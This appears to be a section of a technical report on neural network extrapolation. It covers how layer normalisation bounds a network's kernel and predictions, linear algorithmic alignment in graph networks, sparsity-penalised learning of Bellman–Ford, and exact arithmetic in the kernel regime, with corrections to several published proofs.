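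In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a helpful representation can greatly reduce error outside the training data but is not always enough. They trained two otherwise identical tanh networks on the sine function between −π and π, giving one the raw input x and the other the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an error of 0.3% on the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with the raw input and 0.3% with the pair. For the target x², taking logarithms of both input and output gives a straight line. Linear regression on these logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the training data, but a neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

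The choice of optimiser can also affect how a network extrapolates. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that optimisers differ in the kind of solution they reach as well as in speed, and that designers could choose an optimiser for the kind of solution it produces, much as they choose an architecture. Ziomek and colleagues cite a study in which the optimiser affected extrapolation in neural networks that model the forces between atoms.

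Rocha and colleagues treat the drift towards a constant as another form of the same failure, since neither a straight line nor an average label reproduces the law behind the data. They attribute the difference to the softmax, which keeps outputs between 0 and 1, to normalisation layers, and to unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs, which leave the output determined by little more than the bias terms. The last of these fits the measurements of Kang and colleagues better than the other two. They saw the drift with squared error, where no softmax limits the output, and saw similar internal trends without normalisation layers.

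## How normalisation layers and built-in structure change extrapolation

To keep a network's predictions from continuing in a straight line, a designer can add an operation that stops them from growing, or build the nonlinear part of the task into the network so that the trained parts only have to learn something linear. The worked examples and the corrections to published proofs in this section are original to this report.

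### What layer normalisation does to the kernel

*Layer normalisation* takes the values of all the units in a layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a two-layer network with bias terms applies it to the hidden units just before the ReLU. If the weights and biases start as standard normal, the values in a very wide layer have mean zero and standard deviation |x̂|, where x̂ = (x, 1) is the input with a 1 appended. Dividing by |x̂| is equivalent to rescaling x̂ to length 1, so the network's output depends only on the direction of x̂. Along a ray tv, that direction approaches the direction of (v, 0) as t grows, so the predictions level off.

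Ziomek and colleagues prove that the kernel of such a network depends on its two inputs only through the angle θ between their longer vectors. Their proof misapplies the law of large numbers to a matrix and loses part of a derivative, but the conclusion stands. The corrected calculation gives

K(x, x′) = 2 cos θ (1 − θ/π) + sin θ/π

which is the earlier kernel divided by |x̂||x̂′|. At x = x′ it equals 2 however far the input is from the data, whereas the earlier kernel equals 2|x̂|² there and grows without limit.

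The main theorem is more general and shows that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected ReLU network of any depth is enough to keep K(x, x) below some constant C for all x. The signal grows in proportion to the input until it reaches the normalisation, which divides it by a number that grows at the same rate. The result also extends to other activations such as GELU.

For networks without layer normalisation, Ziomek and colleagues prove that some finite training set makes the average prediction unbounded, but not every training set does this. With inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 0.709, 1 and 0.709, the two-layer kernel fit has a final slope of zero on both sides. Their remark that such a network's function space contains only functions that grow without bound is therefore too strong.

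### A bound from the minimum norm

The bound on predictions takes two lines. The trained function is f(x) = φ(x)·β, where φ(x) has squared length K(x, x), at most C, and the minimum-norm β has squared length y·H⁻¹y. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

|f(x)| ≤ √(C · y·H⁻¹y)

for every x, where H is again the training kernel matrix and y the vector of labels. Like the earlier kernel results, the bound leaves out the contribution of a random initial function.

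In the three-point example with labels 1, 0 and 1, the bound is 2.45. Beyond the data, the normalised network's prediction rises slightly to about 1.15 and then settles at 1.12. Without normalisation, the prediction reaches about 80 at x = 101.

Ziomek and colleagues print a different bound, which cannot be right because it grows only with the square root of the largest label. For labels of 100, 0 and 100 in the example, their formula gives a limit of about 73, but the network fits the data and so predicts 100 at x = 1. A correct version is |y|√(C/λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. An extended theorem in their appendix also puts the absolute value inside the average over initialisations. If every label is zero, this would imply that every network outputs zero everywhere, but a single network keeps part of its random initial function.

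The bound assumes that training finds the interpolant with the smallest norm. Any other interpolant with function norm R satisfies |f(x)| ≤ R√C, but R can be arbitrarily large. Similarly, no bound covers all the parameter settings that minimise the training loss. Ziomek and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.4 by constructing a network with layer normalisation that can reproduce everything a network without it can do.

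The extra hidden unit from the first section, which was inactive on all the data, gives a simpler example. If this unit comes after the normalisation, changing its output weight c still doesn't affect the loss. For each fixed c, a finite network's predictions are bounded because normalised vectors all have the same length. But the bound grows with c, so no single bound holds for all values of c.

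### Bounded predictions in practice

Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks with layer normalisation on a sinusoid, a line and a parabola, and their predictions quickly levelled off outside the data. It made little difference whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the second or both. They also plotted the kernels of the untrained networks for inputs from −25 to 25. The values soon reached a ceiling with normalisation, but were orders of magnitude larger and kept rising with distance without it.

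They then used a dataset of 45,730 proteins, each described by nine physical and chemical measurements, to predict a measure of how far the atoms' positions deviate between structures. They trained the networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested extrapolation on the larger ones. The table gives R², averaged over ten runs. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average label of the test set.

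| Method | R² on small proteins | R² on large proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before both layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first layer | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The unnormalised network made more extreme predictions on the large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area, which fits the theory. XGBoost's predictions are normally bounded too, because it adds up decision trees that each predict a constant beyond their last split, yet it did worst on the large proteins. Boundedness alone therefore does not explain the improvement, and where the predictions level off must also matter.

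The other practical test was predicting age from photographs of faces. The networks were trained on faces the dataset labels White, Black, Asian or Indian, and tested on faces it labels "Others". A fixed, pretrained image network supplied the features. Over 250 runs, R² on the unfamiliar group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first trained layer and 0.42 with normalisation before both trained layers. Ziomek and colleagues report that normalisation before the second layer alone did worse than either, but still clearly better than none. On familiar groups, all the networks performed about equally well. This test gives the theorem weaker support because the theorem concerns inputs of growing length, and nothing suggests that faces from an unfamiliar group produce longer feature vectors.

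A bounded prediction is wrong whenever the true function keeps growing, as Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge. When the target is f(x) = x and the training examples are at x = −1 and x = 1, the normalised network in the kernel regime predicts 0.91 at x = 10 and tends to 0.84 farther out, while the unnormalised one predicts 6.43 at x = 10. Layer normalisation can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. If the network has no bias terms and normalises straight after its first linear layer, doubling the input does not change the output, so the network cannot output 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2.

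### Leaving only a linear step to learn

Xu and colleagues propose that a network can extrapolate on a nonlinear task if its architecture or input features already contain the nonlinear steps, so that the trained modules only need to compute linear functions. They call this *linear algorithmic alignment* and study it mainly in graph neural networks, which work on nodes joined by edges. In each round, a module (a small trained network) turns information from each of a node's neighbours into a message, and the node combines these messages, usually by adding them. A final readout combines information from the nodes into one answer. Every node uses the same modules, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size.

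Their Theorem 3 concerns the maximum degree of a graph, the number of neighbours of its best-connected node. If every node starts with the number 1, adding over neighbours gives each node's degree, so the only nonlinear step left is taking the maximum, which the readout does. The theorem uses four numbers from each training graph: the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. If four training graphs have linearly independent lists of these numbers, a one-round network trained in the kernel regime learns the maximum degree exactly, for graphs of every size.

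The proof uses a network with no nonlinearity except the maximum, and for that network a stronger result follows from elementary algebra. Each hidden unit multiplies the degrees by a weight w and takes the maximum over nodes. This selects the largest degree if w is positive and the smallest if w is negative. Whatever its weights, the whole network therefore computes

A · (largest degree) + B · (smallest degree)

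for some numbers A and B. The other two numbers in the theorem arise because the proof counts tied nodes separately when it differentiates the maximum, although a tie does not change the derivative.

Two suitable graphs are thus enough, at any width. A star with four leaves has largest degree 4 and smallest degree 1, and a path of five nodes has 2 and 1. Fitting both requires 4A + B = 4 and 2A + B = 2, so A = 1 and B = 0. The kernel regime still minimises the function norm, but this has no effect because only one interpolant fits the data. The norm does affect the result if every node in each training graph has the same degree, because fitting the data then requires only A + B = 1, and the minimum-norm choice is A = B = ½. For a star with 100 leaves, that network predicts 50.5 instead of the correct value of 100.

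Xu and colleagues also state, as Corollary 1, that a network which adds in both places, over neighbours and in the readout, does not extrapolate well on this task. Their proof says that the maximum is not a composition of piecewise linear functions. That is false, since

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

and the right-hand side needs only one ReLU unit and a linear term. For the one-round network with identical node features, the conclusion holds for a different reason. Adding up all the degrees gives twice the number of edges, so the output can depend only on that number. A star and a path with four edges each have maximum degrees of 4 and 2, but the network has to give them the same answer. This failure has nothing to do with straight lines far from the data, and it can occur on graphs of familiar size.

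In the experiments, the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes, and the test graphs were random graphs of varied density with 50 to 100 nodes. Networks with a maximum readout extrapolated much better than those with a sum. The difference was smaller on graphs like the training set, perhaps because the number of edges in a random graph roughly predicts its maximum degree. Training on trees, random graphs or complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge, led to good extrapolation, while training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has degree 4 led to larger errors.

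Xu and colleagues say that this pattern agrees with Theorem 3, but complete graphs do not meet the theorem's condition, because all nodes in each complete graph have the same degree. The condition may not be necessary for these networks, which contained ReLU modules that the proof leaves out. Complete graphs of this size do at least give the network a range of degrees, from 19 to 29, whereas every node in a cycle has degree 2.

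### Shortest paths and gravity

The length of the shortest path between two nodes is a harder target. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes it by repeatedly updating the distance to each node u to the minimum of d(v) + w(v, u) over the neighbours v of u, where d(v) is the shortest distance found so far from the source to v and w(v, u) is the length of the edge between v and u. A graph network that takes the minimum of its messages can copy this algorithm if its modules learn to add two numbers, which is a linear task. If the network adds its messages instead, its modules would have to learn to compute the minimum.

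Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths up to 10. The source and target were at most three edges apart, and the networks ran for three rounds. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated better than those that added. Their errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. Directions missing from the training data, which make networks extrapolate poorly on linear targets, matter less in this task because distances and edge lengths are never negative in the training or test graphs.

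For the gravity task, Xu and colleagues changed the input features instead of the architecture. The networks had to predict the velocities of three stars a moment later from their masses, positions and velocities. In the training data the stars were at least 30 metres apart. In one test they were 1 to 20 metres apart, and in another their masses were doubled. The networks extrapolated poorly with the original features, but improved when each pair of stars had an extra feature equal to the mass of the attracting star times the vector towards it, divided by the cube of the distance.

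This feature is Newton's law of gravity except for a constant. A star 1 metre away pulls 900 times as hard as one 30 metres away, but with this feature the modules only have to multiply and add. Xu and colleagues note that the feature adds no information the network did not already have. But it contains nearly everything the network would otherwise have had to learn about gravity, so the experiment mostly tests whether a linear rule carries over to larger numbers.

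### A sparsity penalty that leads to Bellman–Ford

A module that can learn addition may still learn something else that fits the training graphs. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) prevent this by penalising the number of nonzero parameters. Their theorem covers networks of any width that take the minimum over messages and does not rely on the kernel regime.

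Suppose the network has L rounds, its modules have m layers each, and the target is K steps of Bellman–Ford. The proof counts parameters:

1. A network can carry out the K steps exactly with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters. This is 10 when all three numbers are 2.
2. Fitting the chosen training graphs accurately is impossible with fewer.
3. A network close to the smallest possible penalised loss therefore has exactly this many, which forces each round to work with a single number per node, scaled by a few constants.
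4. The remaining training graphs fix those constants.

The training graphs are few and small, and nearly all are simple paths with carefully chosen edge lengths. If the penalised loss is within a small enough ε of its minimum, the network's distances have a relative error of at most Mε on every graph with non-negative edge lengths, whatever its size. M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that can be reached from the source. The minimum is known in advance, so a user can check whether a trained network's loss is close enough to it.

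The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a network that meets its condition. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of nonzero parameters, because small changes to the weights do not alter it. Nerem and colleagues therefore trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, then confirmed that the trained network met the theorem's condition. For two steps of Bellman–Ford, the average error on a mixture of cycles, complete graphs and random graphs was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

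They also tested sparse random graphs of 1,000 nodes, where the average relative error was 0.35% with the penalty and 1.8% without it. Running the trained network three times in a row, to carry out six steps, gave errors of 0.41% and 9.5%. So on these graphs the built-in minimum was fairly accurate for two steps even without the penalty, and the penalty mattered most when errors could build up. The designer supplied that minimum, the number of steps, the starting distances and a training set that exposes each parameter, and training set the constants.

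### Exact arithmetic in the kernel regime

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) return to the function norm. They study infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, and put the structure in the training data instead of the architecture.

One approach breaks an algorithm into local rules, such as "if both bits in this column are 1, set the carry bit". Each rule becomes one training example, and an encoding turns the examples into perpendicular vectors of length 1. The current state usually matches several rules at once, so the network's input is the sum of the matching examples, rescaled to length 1. The network outputs the next state, a program rounds each output to 0 or 1, and the result becomes the next input. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples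 and at most 20 steps, although there are over a million possible pairs.

The minimum-norm function handles these unseen combinations because its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, with one weight for all the matching examples and another for all the rest. If 10 of the 40 examples match, the kernel formula gives weights of 0.191 and −0.026. In addition, a bit that should be 1 gets its label from one matching example and from at most one other, so its output is at least 0.165. A bit that should be 0 gets labels only from examples that do not match, so its output is negative. The sign therefore gives the correct bit. (The published theorem states the signs the wrong way round, but its proof has them right.)

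This describes the average over random initialisations, and single networks are much less reliable. With the paper's initialisation, the outputs in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a bit whose average is −0.026 comes out positive about a third of the time. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore average many independently trained networks before rounding. By their formula, they need about 380 networks to get one step right on this one input with 99% probability. To cover all inputs and steps, the number of networks must grow roughly with the square of the number of bits.

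They prove the same kind of result for multiplication, which needs 210 examples and 430 steps for 10-bit numbers, and for an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative". That single instruction is enough to write any computer program, so the trained networks can run any program that fits in a fixed amount of memory. The designer provides every rule as a separate example, along with the encoding, the rounding and the loop, so the networks do not discover the program or the rules. Their contribution is to apply several rules correctly at once after seeing each of them alone.

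This is extrapolation to new combinations, not to larger inputs. A network trained to add 10-bit numbers cannot accept 11-bit ones without more input units and new training. The Bellman–Ford network can accept graphs of any size because it applies the same modules at every node.
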